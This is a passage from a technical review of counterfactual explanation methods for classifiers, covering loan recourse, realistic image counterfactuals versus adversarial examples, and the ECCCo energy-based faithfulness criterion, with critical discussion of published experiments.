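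Another experiment avoids that problem by keeping the encoder fixed and retraining only the classifier from different random starting weights. With one encoder for film reviews, accuracy was the same to two decimal places in every run, while the success rate varied by 33 points. The variation in success rate ranged from 6 points to 59. The largest was for a combined image and text model whose accuracy varied by 2 points. The distance to the decision boundary predicted success much better than accuracy did, and Gemou and colleagues improved the predictions further by adding a measure of how close the case was to examples of the target class.

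The study did not involve loans or transfer counterfactuals from one model to another, so it cannot show whether constrained advice lasts longer. It also changed the encoders' outputs rather than the images or texts themselves. But if credit models behave similarly, a refused applicant's chance of having a short route to approval may depend on the model's random starting weights, and a lender that chose its model by accuracy alone would not notice.

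### A profile that someone has and a profile that this person can reach

Advice is useless to someone who cannot follow it, even if it would satisfy every model. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student from the Middle East who is refused an American visa to attend a conference. Students from other countries with the same field of study and a similar academic record may well have received one. Such a profile is plausible, but the student cannot change their place of birth. The survey also describes the reverse case, in which every step is feasible but the resulting profile is so unusual that the model cannot classify it with confidence.

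The density condition p(x′ | y′) ≥ δ cannot distinguish these cases because it tests only the endpoint of a change, x′, and does not include the applicant, x. Whether a change is actionable depends on the starting point and on the person. Karimi and colleagues therefore sort features by what people can do about them. An applicant can change a bank balance directly. A credit score changes only as a result of other things, such as regular repayments, and a birthplace never changes. Some actions also depend on others. For example, a patient can have heart surgery only after medication has brought their blood pressure under control.

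Asemota and Hooker (2024), in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, tried to get closer to what people can do by using records of the same people at two points in time. Each person i supplies an observed change Dᵢ, the later record minus the earlier one. The longitudinal distance of a counterfactual x′ compares the proposed change with the s most similar observed ones:

L(x, x′) = the smallest possible average of ‖(x′ − x) − Dᵢ‖ over s observed changes

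The measure scales each feature by how much it usually changes, so altering a feature that rarely changes counts heavily. It also accounts for combinations of changes. People change profession or gain years in their current job, but hardly anyone does both at once, so a counterfactual that requires both scores badly.

The first test used MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, with measurements at admission and about four hours later. A random forest predicted acute respiratory failure from 1,350 features, and DiCE produced ten counterfactuals for each of 229 patients whom the forest classified as at risk. When DiCE could alter any feature, 74 per cent of its counterfactuals changed something that had not changed for any patient in the records. About half altered a fixed attribute such as religion or hospital ward. Fewer than a third of the patients received any counterfactual that passed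 a lenient test, which required only that every change be of a kind seen at least once in the records.

Asemota and Hooker then allowed DiCE to change only vital signs. Every counterfactual it found now passed, but it found them for only 120 of the 229 patients. They achieved this improvement with a short list of permitted features, without modeling the data's density.

The second test used census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Each person appears in these records only once, so Asemota and Hooker simulated changes over time, letting people age, gain qualifications and swap jobs with others of similar education. They compared a search that favoured small changes to few features with one that favoured small changes resembling the simulated ones.

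| | Threshold $30,000: ordinary | Threshold $30,000: longitudinal | Threshold $50,000: ordinary | Threshold $50,000: longitudinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid counterfactuals, average per person | 96% | 90% | 93% | 53% |
| People with no valid counterfactual | 0% | 3% | 2% | 22% |
| Counterfactuals that change a fixed attribute | 73% | 0% | 84% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row are not very informative, since nobody in the simulation changed race, sex or nationality. The paper also treats marital status as fixed, although people do marry. The loss of valid counterfactuals is more informative. When fewer people have the desired outcome, as at the higher threshold, a given person may have no realistic way to get it.

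In one case, the model predicted that an unmarried 33-year-old Black woman, an executive in the federal government, earned less than $50,000. The ordinary search changed her into a married white "husband", or a wife from Scotland. The longitudinal search moved her into transport work, but the model still predicted an income below the threshold. Neither search gave usable advice, but the ordinary counterfactuals indicate that the model relies on race, sex and marriage, which someone who saw only the longitudinal ones would not learn. Asemota and Hooker add that density constraints may serve ethnic minorities worse, because the data are densest around the majority.

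Observed changes are better evidence of what people can reach than density is, but they are still indirect. A record that someone's income rose does not show whether they tried to raise it or how they did so. This problem is clearest in the hospital data, since patients do not choose their vital signs. Plečko and colleagues add that most methods assume a person who reapplies differs only in the recommended changes, although other circumstances may have changed in the meantime. They propose learning the effects of recourse from records of the same people before and after they acted on a recommendation.

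Advice can also stop working because other applicants follow it. A profile that was common among successful applicants last year may no longer be good enough once many people have followed the same advice. In *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, Ceccon and Radanović (2025) model settings in which people compete for a limited number of places and the recommendations themselves change who applies later. Their method is designed to find advice that will stay valid for a set period while the person carries it out.

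### Which parts of the argument hold

Defenders of the constraint are right that unconstrained searches often produce useless advice, such as requesting a negative loan amount or changing religion. But designers can prevent many of these faults by specifying which features can change and within what limits.

A realistic profile may not be one the applicant can reach, as the visa example shows. A lender with neither records of how applicants' profiles change nor causal knowledge can still use density as a rough filter, but this cannot replace asking applicants what they can change.

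The best-supported claim is that constrained advice tends to stay valid longer when the lender changes its model. It outlasted most nearest counterfactuals but required more effort from the applicant, and Stable Neighbor Search did even better without the constraint. Whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends on how likely the lender is to change its model and how much a second refusal would hurt the applicant. None of these experiments followed real applicants who acted on the advice.

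The argument also assumed that people want to understand the decision, and the constraint may hinder that understanding. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) asked 100 people to play a game in which they chose plants to feed a group of aliens and tried to make the group grow. After every two choices, the game showed players what they could have fed the aliens for a better result. Half the players saw the nearest counterfactual, and the others saw the nearest one that appeared in the training data. The researchers, including Artelt and Hammer, who had proposed the density condition described earlier, expected players to learn more from the constrained version. Players learned better from the nearest counterfactuals, and the two groups rated the explanations similarly.

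The game favored nearest counterfactuals because every combination of plants was possible, including those missing from the training data. In lending, some combinations are missing because no applicant could have them. Still, the players had to learn how a system responds to its inputs, and for that purpose the constraint moved the examples further from their own choices without making the examples more feasible.

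## Image classifiers: realistic pictures versus adversarial noise

Images are the strongest case for some kind of constraint on counterfactuals. The nearest counterfactuals for loan applicants were often absurd, but a borrower who is told to hold a negative number of property loans can at least see which entry the search changed. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers, none of which means much alone, and its nearest counterfactual is often an adversarial example that looks the same as the original. Such a counterfactual is useless as advice, and an auditor learns little from it except that the classifier is fragile.

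### Why a search over pixels ends in noise

Many image methods search by gradient ascent. At each step they calculate how the classifier's confidence in the target class, f_t, responds to a small change in each pixel, and then move all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it fastest:

x ← x + η ∂f_t/∂x

Here η sets the size of the step, and the search stops once the confidence passes a chosen threshold.

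*Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals With Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using a classifier that detects blond hair in CelebA, a collection of face photographs. The search started from a picture of a person who was not blond and raised the classifier's confidence in "blond" to about 99 per cent. The person still did not look blond, and the difference between the original and altered pictures resembled unstructured noise.

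They explain this with the manifold hypothesis. The classifier trains only on real pictures, which determine how its confidence should vary between realistic pictures but leave its behaviour in other directions largely unspecified. Since the manifold has far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel values, most directions lead off it, and the steepest one very probably does too. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2021) describes a similar account from the early literature, in which adversarial examples lie mainly in regions of low probability. Accuracy scores therefore don't reveal them, just as they didn't reveal the oddities in the iris maps.

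### What makes an example adversarial

Counterfactuals and adversarial examples can come from the same optimisation problem, but Freiesleben argues that they differ in two ways. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. A counterfactual should also be as close to the original as possible, whereas an attacker can tolerate a larger change.

One of Freiesleben's examples is a lender whose model has learned that people with more pets tend to repay their loans. An applicant claims two more pets than they own and gets the loan, although nothing about their finances has changed. In another, a postal service pays customers €5 for each misdirected letter. An attacker can collect the money by adding a few dots around a handwritten 0 so that the sorting software classifies it as a 5.

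This distinction alone is not enough to decide which counterfactuals to reject. "You would have got the loan with two more pets" is a good explanation and an alarming one. When a model relies on a feature it should ignore, changing only that feature will often produce an input that the model gets wrong, so an auditor looking for flaws wants to find these errors.

Nobody can see what changed in the picture that the classifier calls blond, which is a different problem. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) adopts Kieran Browne and Ben Swift's distinction between explanatory and adversarial changes, which they call the "semantic divide". A change that people can understand, such as lighter hair, is explanatory, and a scatter of altered pixels is adversarial. The divide depends on what people can interpret, but methods often substitute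 the manifold, which depends on which pictures occur.

### Searching through a generative model

Dombrowski and colleagues keep gradient ascent but take its steps in the latent space of a normalizing flow. The flow is a generative model g that they train to convert lists of random numbers, which make up the latent space, into pictures. It can also run in reverse, converting pictures into lists.

1. Run the flow backwards to find the list z that produces the original picture.
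2. Adjust z in the direction that most increases the classifier's confidence in the target class for the picture g(z).
3. Repeat until the confidence passes the threshold, then return g(z).

Each step changes the picture by approximately λ J Jᵀ ∂f_t/∂x, where λ is the step size and J records how each pixel responds to each number in z. This is the ordinary pixel step multiplied by J Jᵀ. The flow starts from a bell curve that is equally wide in every latent direction. If real pictures lie in a thin layer around the manifold, the flow must shrink that width almost to zero in the directions that lead off the manifold, so moving z in those directions barely changes the picture. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a well-trained flow, the corresponding part of J Jᵀ shrinks to zero as the layer gets thinner.

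The invented lender from the first section illustrates the effect of this factor. Income and debt have a correlation of 0.99, so for a perfect flow J Jᵀ is the matrix with rows (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1). The lender's score is 2 × income − debt, and its gradient is (2, −1), which points toward more income and less debt. Multiplying by the matrix gives (1.01, 0.98), so the latent search raises income and debt almost equally. It reaches the boundary at about (−0.03, −0.06), close to the average person. The reversed rule, which rewards debt, gives almost the same direction, (0.98, 1.01), so this search doesn't distinguish the two lenders either.

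With photographs, the flow mostly suppresses noise that no viewer could interpret, so the loss is usually easier to accept. Starting from the same kind of face, the latent search also reached 99 per cent confidence in "blond", but it lightened the hair and left the face and background largely unchanged. On chest X-rays, it brightened the centre of the image until the heart looked enlarged.

An adversarial example is very close to the original picture in pixel space but far from it in latent space. On the face data, Dombrowski and colleagues report that the pixel search moved a picture by an average of 2.84 in pixel space and 474 in latent space, while the latent search moved it by 19.1 in pixel space and 138 in latent space. In a test where they knew the exact manifold, a spiral in three dimensions, the median distance from the manifold was 2.34 for the ordinary search and 0.01 for the latent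 search.

They also trained simpler classifiers on the same tasks and found that these classifiers assigned the latent search's pictures to the target class much more often than the adversarial examples. This is good evidence that the pictures show the target class, but weaker evidence that they explain the original classifier. If the original classifier recognises blond people by the background, an accurate counterfactual changes the background, and a second classifier that doesn't rely on the background should keep its prediction.

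One of the paper's examples shows how the constraint can conceal a flaw in a classifier. Suppose every circle in a dataset is twice as large as every square. A classifier may then learn to sort the shapes by size. Dombrowski and colleagues say that counterfactuals would expose this by showing larger squares and smaller circles. But the dataset contains no large squares, so a flow that had learned it perfectly would tend to turn a small square into a large circle. Because both size and shape change, a viewer could not tell which mattered to the classifier.

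### When a poor picture explains more

In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) object to the field's emphasis on picture quality. Quality matters when editing a photograph, but an explanation is supposed to show how a classifier works. They argue that a low-quality picture that clearly exposes a flaw is worth more than a high-quality one that does not. In their example, a classifier relies on the background, and a counterfactual should reveal this in a form that people can understand.

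This sounds like the critics' case against the constraint, but Bender and colleagues keep the constraint. They define fidelity as requiring that the change be plausible in practice and that the classifier respond strongly to it. The first requirement concerns the data, so their "fidelity" is broader than faithfulness to the model.

They add that staying on the manifold is not enough. A classifier's output can also have small, erratic bumps along the manifold that reflect little of its general behavior. A search for the smallest realistic change may exploit one of them and return a realistic picture that is still adversarial. Their method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, combines four mechanisms to address these problems.

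- **Diffusion model.** This generative model learns to remove noise from pictures. The search passes each candidate through it, which suppresses changes that lead off the manifold.
- **Smoothed copy.** A second network learns to imitate the classifier on altered and blended pictures. Its design makes its output vary more gradually, and the search follows its gradient instead of the classifier's.
- **Sparsity.** A penalty discourages widespread changes, and at every step the method restores parts of the original picture.
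- **Forced diversity.** After finding one counterfactual, the method blocks the changes it used, so the next one must change something else. If the first removes a person's bow tie, the second has to leave it on and might remove a hat.

On the blond-hair task, requiring diverse counterfactuals exposed a flaw in the classifier. The method changed the prediction from "blond" to "not blond" by darkening the hair, but also by adding a beard. A user who saw only the darker hair might have concluded that the classifier was sound.

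### How well it works

Bender and colleagues compared their method with three earlier ones, ACE, DiME and FastDiME, which also use diffusion models. Four of the six tests involved a classifier known to rely on an irrelevant feature. In two, they added a copyright tag more often to smiling faces. In a third, the classifier had to judge the brightness of a small square but relied on the background, whose brightness was correlated with the square's. In the fourth, all the cancerous tissue samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

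They counted how often each method changed the classifier's label, and how often the same picture also changed the label given by a newly trained copy. They then simulated a repair, in which a program given the right answers used the counterfactuals to propose corrections to the training data, and they retrained the classifier. "Errors removed" is the resulting fall in errors on test data that lacks the misleading correlation.

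| Task and network | Labels changed | Of these, also changed on a new copy | Errors removed | Errors removed by best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, ResNet-18 | 81.0% | 92.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Blond hair, ResNet-18 | 91.0% | 97.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Smiling with tag, ResNet-18 | 94.0% | 100% | 69.6% | 37.8% |
| Smiling with tag, vision transformer | 66.5% | 63.9% | 30.9% | 16.0% |
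| Squares, ResNet-18 | 100% | 96.1% | 93.4% | 9.3% |
| Tissue, ResNet-18 | 53.0% | 100% | 22.0% | 16.3% |

The third column leaves out every picture for which the method failed. Multiplying the second and third columns gives the share of all pictures that changed label on both networks. For ordinary smiles, that share is 75 per cent, against 97 per cent for ACE. For tissue, it is 53 per cent, against about 47 per cent for FastDiME, a smaller lead than the perfect score suggests.

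The repair results are more persuasive, because they measure whether the explanations help someone fix the classifier. Repairs based on some rival explanations made the classifier worse; those based on DiME increased errors on the tissue data by 3.8 per cent. A real developer would probably benefit less than the simulated one, whose judgements about which changes should matter were always correct.

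The team then removed one mechanism at a time and repeated the squares test.

| Version | Labels changed | Of these, also changed on a new copy | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 100% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| No diffusion model | 48.5% | 41.4% | 32.8% |
| No smoothed copy | 2.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| No sparsity | 100% | 93.6% | 68.7% |
| No forced diversity | 98.0% | 89.0% | 89.9% |

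Removing the diffusion model reduced repair by about 60 percentage points, so the constraint helped with the critics' own goal of finding and fixing a flaw. But without the smoothed copy, the diffusion model was almost useless, because the search hardly ever changed a label. These figures come from one artificial dataset in which only four things vary, so the relative importance of the diffusion model and the smoothed copy could be different for real photographs.

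### Whether smoothing creates a new gap

Altmeyer and colleagues worried that a generative model puts a second model between the explanation and the classifier. The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer adds a third model, the smoothed copy of the classifier. If the copy differs from the classifier, the search may favor changes that affect the copy's predictions but not the classifier's.

The method's one safeguard is that the search stops only when the original classifier changes its decision, so every counterfactual it returns is valid. But a picture usually has many valid counterfactuals, and the copy influences which ones the user sees. If the classifier responds to both a beard and a subtle texture that the copy has smoothed away, the user will probably see a counterfactual that changes the beard rather than the texture.

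The test on a newly trained copy cannot show whether this happens. That copy also learned by imitating the classifier, so it may be missing the same quirks as the smoothed copy. A counterfactual that exploits a real weakness in the classifier could therefore fail the test even though it describes the classifier accurately. The score is useful for measuring whether a change reflects a broad tendency, but it does not measure faithfulness.

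The repairs are better evidence that the gap is tolerable. When the developer used the explanations to retrain the original classifier, its errors fell by 93 per cent on the squares and 70 per cent on the tagged faces. That should not have happened if the explanations had mainly reflected peculiarities of the copy. So smoothing seems acceptable for finding the main features that a classifier wrongly relies on. It is a poor choice for judging how easily an attacker could fool the system, because it removes the bumps that the attacker would use.

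*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) simplifies the classifier further by approximating it with a linear model that works on another network's description of the picture. The method then edits components of that description, keeping each one within the range found in a validation set. The paper calls this "a trust region rather than a manifold guarantee", because components that are each within their normal range can still form a combination that never occurs. The linear approximation simplifies the search, but it may miss more of what the classifier does.

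### Adversarial examples on the manifold

In an ICLR paper, Zaher and colleagues share the concern about realistic adversarial examples. The 2017 paper on counterfactuals suggested that adversarial examples differ from useful counterfactuals partly because they do not come from a "possible world". Zaher and colleagues reply that researchers have since produced adversarial examples on the manifold, often with generative models. They think a better measure of distance can solve the problem.

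Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics, a two-phase method, measures how close two pictures are using a separate network trained to resist adversarial changes. Two pictures count as close if they produce similar activity in several of this network's layers. Noise that would fool an ordinary classifier has little effect on that activity, so adding it does not help the search for a counterfactual.

1. Choose any real picture of the target class, such as a dog if the original shows a cat. In a generative model's latent space, find the shortest path between the two pictures by the new measure.
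2. Release the dog end of the path and pull it towards the cat. At intervals, move the endpoint to the picture on the path that is closest to the cat and that the classifier still calls a dog.

Earlier methods start from the cat picture and follow the local gradient, which can lead to the first adversarial region along the way. A path that initially has a real picture at each end is less likely to get stuck in such a region.

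On animal photographs, the new method changed the classifier's label for 95 per cent of pictures, about as often as four earlier methods (92 to 98 per cent), but its pictures were much more realistic. On a measure of distance from real pictures that uses an adversarially trained network, where lower is better, the new method scored 9.1 and the others between 28.3 and 50.1. This measure favours the new method, which is built on a similar network, but that method also did best on the standard version, scoring 8.3 against 12.7 for the next-best method.

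One competing method was Dombrowski and colleagues' latent search, run here with a generator that is not exactly invertible. It scored 46.7, and some of its pictures had visible faults, such as an unnaturally long face. Zaher and colleagues describe these pictures as off the manifold, but they define the manifold as the set of pictures that the generator can produce, and the latent search produces only pictures in that set. The generator can evidently produce unrealistic pictures, so restricting a search to its output does not guarantee a realistic result.

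The new method also loses some faithfulness to the classifier. The classifier does not affect which pictures count as close, and mainly determines how far along the path the label changes. Two classifiers that agree on realistic cats and dogs could therefore receive very similar explanations, even if one was far easier to fool. Such explanations are reasonable for a user who wants to know roughly what the classifier labels as a dog, but a developer who wants to make the classifier less fragile needs the examples that the measure excludes.

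### Boundaries that realistic edits rarely cross

A strict constraint may also leave a user with no counterfactual at all. Zaidi, Bobek and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Counterfactual Transition Graphs*, using recordings of hand movements instead of pictures. Thirty-four people wore a sensor glove while they made six classes of movement: opening and moving a clothes peg, touching their thumb to each fingertip, and turning each of two cubes in either direction. They trained classifiers to tell each of the 15 pairs of classes apart, with an average accuracy of 97 per cent.

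They then took typical recordings from each class and tried to turn them into the other class in the pair. Two methods replaced parts of a recording with segments from recordings of the target class, which should keep the result close to real movement. Two others changed the signal directly, much as a pixel search does. The researchers drew the results as a graph, with a node for each class and a link showing how often attempts between two classes succeeded.

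| Boundary | Replacement methods | Gradient methods |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 pairs | 19% and 30% | 84% and 83% |
| Clothes peg and fingertip touch | 0% and 2% | 80% and 53% |
| Clothes peg and large cube, clockwise | 5% and 1% | 33% and 80% |
| Clothes peg and large cube, anticlockwise | 4% and 1% | 87% and 93% |

The gradient methods crossed these boundaries by moving away from the data. Between the clothes peg and the clockwise turn of the large cube, one gradient method's successful results had a Mahalanobis distance of nearly 50 from typical movements of the target class, compared with about 6 for one of the replacement methods. For images and text, Gemou and colleagues make a related distinction between supported flips, which reach a region containing examples of the target class, and unsupported flips, which only cross the boundary.

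Zaidi and colleagues suggest that realistic edits fail most often on the pairs of movements that the classifier separates most easily. The evidence for this is weak. Across the 15 pairs, the rank correlation between accuracy and ease of crossing from one movement to the other was −0.37 (p = 0.18), which could easily be due to chance. Fingertip touches and anticlockwise turns of the large cube were one of the easiest pairs to tell apart, at 98.9 per cent accuracy, but also one of the easiest to cross.

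The experiment does not establish their other conclusion, that the replacement methods fail where no realistic path exists. Any real recording of the target class that the classifier labels correctly is a constrained counterfactual, although it may be far from the original. The failures show that these two methods could not reach a counterfactual by replacing segments. Replacement also did not always produce realistic movement. In one example the researchers plot, it made the finger joints oscillate implausibly and still did not change the label.

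They recommend reporting such boundaries as dependent on the method instead of averaging the results into one score. Separate results are more useful to an auditor. If a realistic edit fails but a small unrealistic one succeeds, the auditor learns that the classifier can switch its prediction between two movements even though the hand made neither.

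## Explanations only as plausible as the model: ECCCo and counterfactual training

Many of the methods described so far keep a counterfactual realistic by using a second model that has learned what the data look like. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that realism should come from the classifier itself. A search that uses only the classifier should end at a realistic counterfactual if the classifier has learned what its target class looks like. Otherwise, an unrealistic counterfactual is the accurate result, and hiding it would make the classifier look better than it is.

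### Three ways to turn a nine into a seven

Their opening example uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network that labelled over 90 per cent of the test images correctly, without trying to make it resist adversarial examples. They took an image that the network correctly labelled a nine and used three methods to turn it into a seven.

The first, the 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues, penalises distance and produced a picture almost indistinguishable from the original nine. The second, by Schut and colleagues, repeatedly alters whichever pixels most affect the prediction until the classifier is confident, and its picture looked like an adversarial example. The third, REVISE, produced the picture that looked most like a seven.

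The network gave all three pictures a very high probability of being a seven, so all three are valid. Researchers often judge explanations by fidelity, meaning how closely the explanation matches the model's predictions. Fidelity can't distinguish between these pictures because the network itself supplied their labels, which gives every valid counterfactual perfect fidelity. All three also describe the network accurately. To say that one describes it better, we need some idea of what the network typically treats as a seven.

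### Where REVISE gets its realism

Joshi and colleagues proposed REVISE in 2019. Like Pawelczyk and colleagues' method for loan applicants, it searches among the compressed versions that a variational autoencoder produces. It adjusts the compressed version z instead of the pixels, and the autoencoder's decoder f turns z back into an image:

minimise L(f(z), y⁺) + λ d(x, f(z))

Here y⁺ is the target class, L is large when the classifier gives that class a low probability, and d is the distance from the original image x. The decoder produces every candidate, so if the autoencoder is good, they all look like digits.

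Altmeyer and colleagues object to this kind of second model. If a classifier recognises sevens only by the bar across the top, a decoder trained on whole digits will still tend to add a clean diagonal stem, and a person looking at the result would think the classifier uses the stem too.

### Plausible and faithful as two distributions

They turn this complaint into a pair of definitions.

- A counterfactual x′ is plausible if it is a draw from p(x | y⁺), the distribution of real cases in the target class.
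- It is faithful if it is a draw from p_θ(x | y⁺), the distribution of the target class according to the model, whose parameters are θ.

Faithfulness here means consistency with what the model has learned about the data. Earlier sections used the word more broadly, to mean accuracy about the model's behaviour.

The second definition needs some explanation, because an ordinary classifier has no obvious p_θ(x | y⁺). It takes an image and returns the probability of each label. It does not take a label and return the probability of each image. Altmeyer and colleagues get round this with an idea from energy-based modelling. Before a neural network reports probabilities, it computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. They define the energy of an input for a class as the negative of that logit, and treat low-energy inputs as probable ones:

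E_θ(x | y) = −(logit of class y at x), and p_θ(x | y) is proportional to exp(−E_θ(x | y))

An image with a high logit for seven therefore counts as a typical seven in the eyes of the network.

To see what such images look like, they use Langevin sampling. It starts from random noise and repeats the step

x_{j+1} = x_j − (ε²/2) ∇E_θ(x_j | y⁺) + ε r_j

The middle term moves the image toward lower energy, and r_j is fresh random noise that keeps the samples from all settling in the same place. With enough small steps, the samples follow p_θ(x | y⁺).

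Nobody can tell from a single point which distribution it came from, so the experiments use distances. Implausibility is the average distance from the counterfactual to a sample of real training cases in the target class, and unfaithfulness is its average distance to a set of Langevin samples. Lower is better for both. These measures are loose substitutes for the definitions, because a point in the middle of a distribution has a lower average distance to its samples than most points drawn from it.

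### How ECCCo searches

The method is called ECCCo, for Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals. It minimises a sum of four terms:

L(x′, y⁺) + λ₁ d(x, x′) + λ₂ E_θ(x′ | y⁺) + λ₃ Ω(x′)

The first two are familiar. L pushes the counterfactual towards the target class, and d keeps it near the original.

The third term is the energy of the counterfactual. Like L, it raises the logit of the target class, but L depends only on how that logit compares with the others, and it flattens out once the classifier is nearly certain. The energy term keeps rewarding a higher logit after that, which pulls the counterfactual away from the decision boundary and towards whatever the network scores most highly. The search needs no Langevin samples, which the researchers use only to measure unfaithfulness.

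The fourth term, Ω, penalises uncertainty and comes from conformal prediction, a way of attaching a set of possible labels to each input. The designer sets aside some labelled cases and records, for each, one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. The designer then picks an error rate, say 10 per cent, and finds the value q that 90 per cent of these scores do not exceed. For a new input, the set contains every label whose own score is at most q. If q is 0.7, any label with a probability of at least 0.3 gets in. An applicant with a 55 per cent probability of approval would get both "approve" and "refuse", while one with 90 per cent would get only "approve". ECCCo uses a smooth version of the set's size, so that the search can follow its gradient:

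Ω(x′) = max(0, Σ_y C_y(x′) − κ)

C_y ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly label y belongs to the set. κ is either 0 or 1, and when it is 1, a set with a single label incurs no penalty. The penalty works for classifiers that were not designed to estimate uncertainty.

A variant called ECCCo+ searches only along the main directions in which the data vary. This reintroduces some information about the data, though much less than an autoencoder does.

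### What the experiments found

Altmeyer and colleagues tested the methods on three artificial datasets, three tabular datasets of financial or housing data, and two image datasets. For each tabular dataset they drew 50 samples of 100 cases, which produced about 1.5 million counterfactuals per dataset. Every search ran until it converged, so the 2017 method, as tested here, did not stop at the boundary as soon as the label changed.

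They also varied the classifier, using both ordinary neural networks and joint energy models, which learn to label cases and to generate similar ones at the same time. Training a joint energy model lowers the energy it assigns to real cases and raises the energy it assigns to examples it generates by Langevin sampling. The table gives the results for ensembles of five networks on borrowers in the Give Me Some Credit data. The preprint and the version published at the AAAI conference in 2024 report the same figures.

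| Method | Ordinary networks: unfaithfulness | Ordinary networks: implausibility | Joint energy models: unfaithfulness | Joint energy models: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.84 | 2.13 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.79 | 1.81 | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| REVISE | 4.09 | 0.63 | 1.01 | 0.63 |
| Schut's method | 4.04 | 1.21 | 1.34 | 1.21 |
| 2017 method | 4.10 | 0.95 | 1.31 | 0.95 |

With ordinary networks, ECCCo's unfaithfulness score was about 6 per cent lower than REVISE's, but its implausibility score was more than three times as high. Its implausibility was also more than twice that of the 2017 method, which makes no attempt at realism. Altmeyer and colleagues would say that this is the right result for such a network. The distances do suggest that the network learned an unrealistic representation of good borrowers. REVISE's counterfactuals were 0.63 from real borrowers and 4.09 from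 the Langevin samples, so the samples must have been at least about 3.5 from real borrowers.

With joint energy models, plausibility and faithfulness largely coincided. All the methods produced counterfactuals closer to the model's own samples, and ECCCo's implausibility fell from 2.13 to 0.78. But REVISE did better than ECCCo on both measures and equalled ECCCo+ on faithfulness. So when a classifier has learned the distribution of its data reasonably well, using a second model that has also learned it does little harm.

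ECCCo has an advantage that the table leaves out. Over all attempts with the joint energy models, it changed the borrower's details by an average of 1.11, compared with 4.40 for REVISE. It also produced a valid counterfactual 99 per cent of the time, compared with only 60 per cent for REVISE. For a lender who uses such a model, ECCCo's counterfactuals require much smaller changes and are only modestly less realistic. The joint energy ensembles were 74 per cent accurate, almost the same as the 75 per cent for ensembles of ordinary networks.

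The energy term accounts for nearly all of the difference between ECCCo's scores and the 2017 method's. On the ordinary networks, ECCCo scored 4.08 and 0.97 without the energy term, practically the same as the 2017 method, and 3.85 and 2.13 without the conformal term, practically the same as the full method.

ECCCo's advantage in faithfulness does not hold in every setting. With a single ordinary network instead of an ensemble, and counting every attempt, REVISE scored 3.78 and ECCCo scored 3.84 on the same data, a difference well within the variation between runs.

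### The results on handwritten digits

The digits were meant to show why faithfulness matters, but the methods score almost the same on them by this measure. The figures below are for a single ordinary network, and distance is a standard measure of how much two images differ in structure.

| Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 0.243 | 0.420 |
| ECCCo+ | 0.246 | 0.306 |
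| REVISE | 0.248 | 0.301 |
| Schut's method | 0.247 | 0.303 |
| 2017 method | 0.247 | 0.344 |

The gap between ECCCo and REVISE is 2 per cent. It is probably real, since the variation between runs rounds to zero, but it is hard to see what it would mean to a person looking at the images. The 2017 method and REVISE differ by only 0.001, even though their sevens looked so different in the opening example. This measure therefore hardly helps to decide which of those pictures best describes the network.

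The digit results also count against the claim that ECCCo is plausible if and only if the model has learned realistic explanations. With a joint energy model, which should have learned more about what digits look like, ECCCo's implausibility was 0.46, slightly worse than with the ordinary network. The measure may be at fault, since Altmeyer and colleagues found that ECCCo+ images looked much better than REVISE images even though REVISE usually scored better. They also found that REVISE's images improved when its search took larger steps, so the visual comparison depends partly on tuning.

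### Whether the energy describes the classifier

The most obvious worry about these results is that they are circular. ECCCo moves a counterfactual towards low energy, and the unfaithfulness measure is the counterfactual's distance to samples that Langevin sampling has also moved towards low energy, using the same logits. We would therefore expect ECCCo to score well.

The settings make this worse. In theory, the noise in Langevin sampling must match the size of the downhill step. Altmeyer and colleagues follow the common shortcut of setting the two separately, and their noise is about 140 times smaller than their step size requires. Sampling then does little more than descend to the nearest low point, which is close to what ECCCo does.

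On an artificial dataset of two concentric circles, with an ordinary network, REVISE's valid counterfactuals were an average of 0.01 from the samples, while ECCCo's were 0.71 away. (REVISE succeeded less than half of the time.) An average as small as 0.01 means that, at least in these cases, the samples the measure uses to represent what the network has learned about the class were bunched almost at a single point, whereas the real examples were 0.43 from the same counterfactuals.

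The definition itself also has a problem that better sampling would not fix. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits, so adding the same quantity to every logit changes the energy without changing any prediction.

The invented lender from the first section shows how much this matters. Suppose its model has two logits, 0 for refusal and 2 × income − debt for approval, which gives the same rule as before. The energy of approval falls without limit as income rises and debt shrinks. There is no typical approved applicant under this model, and an energy penalty would pull the counterfactual outwards for ever. (Altmeyer and colleagues do report that ECCCo can overshoot unless they restrain the energy term.)

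If we subtract (income² + debt²)/2 from both logits, every applicant still gets the same decision with the same probability. But the model's distribution of approved applicants is now a bell curve centred on an income of 2 and a debt of −1, a profile that practically nobody has. If we instead add the logarithm of the population's density to both logits, the bell curve is centred on (1.01, 0.98), an ordinary profile. All three models make the same predictions for every possible applicant, but the definition counts different counterfactuals as faithful to each.

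The training objective for an ordinary classifier rewards correct probabilities, so it does not directly control the part that all the logits share, and the classifier's energy partly reflects accidents such as its starting weights. Joint energy training does control the shared part, because it compares the energy of real and generated cases. The definition therefore makes good sense for joint energy models but much less for ordinary networks, which are unfortunately the ones on which ECCCo and REVISE disagreed.

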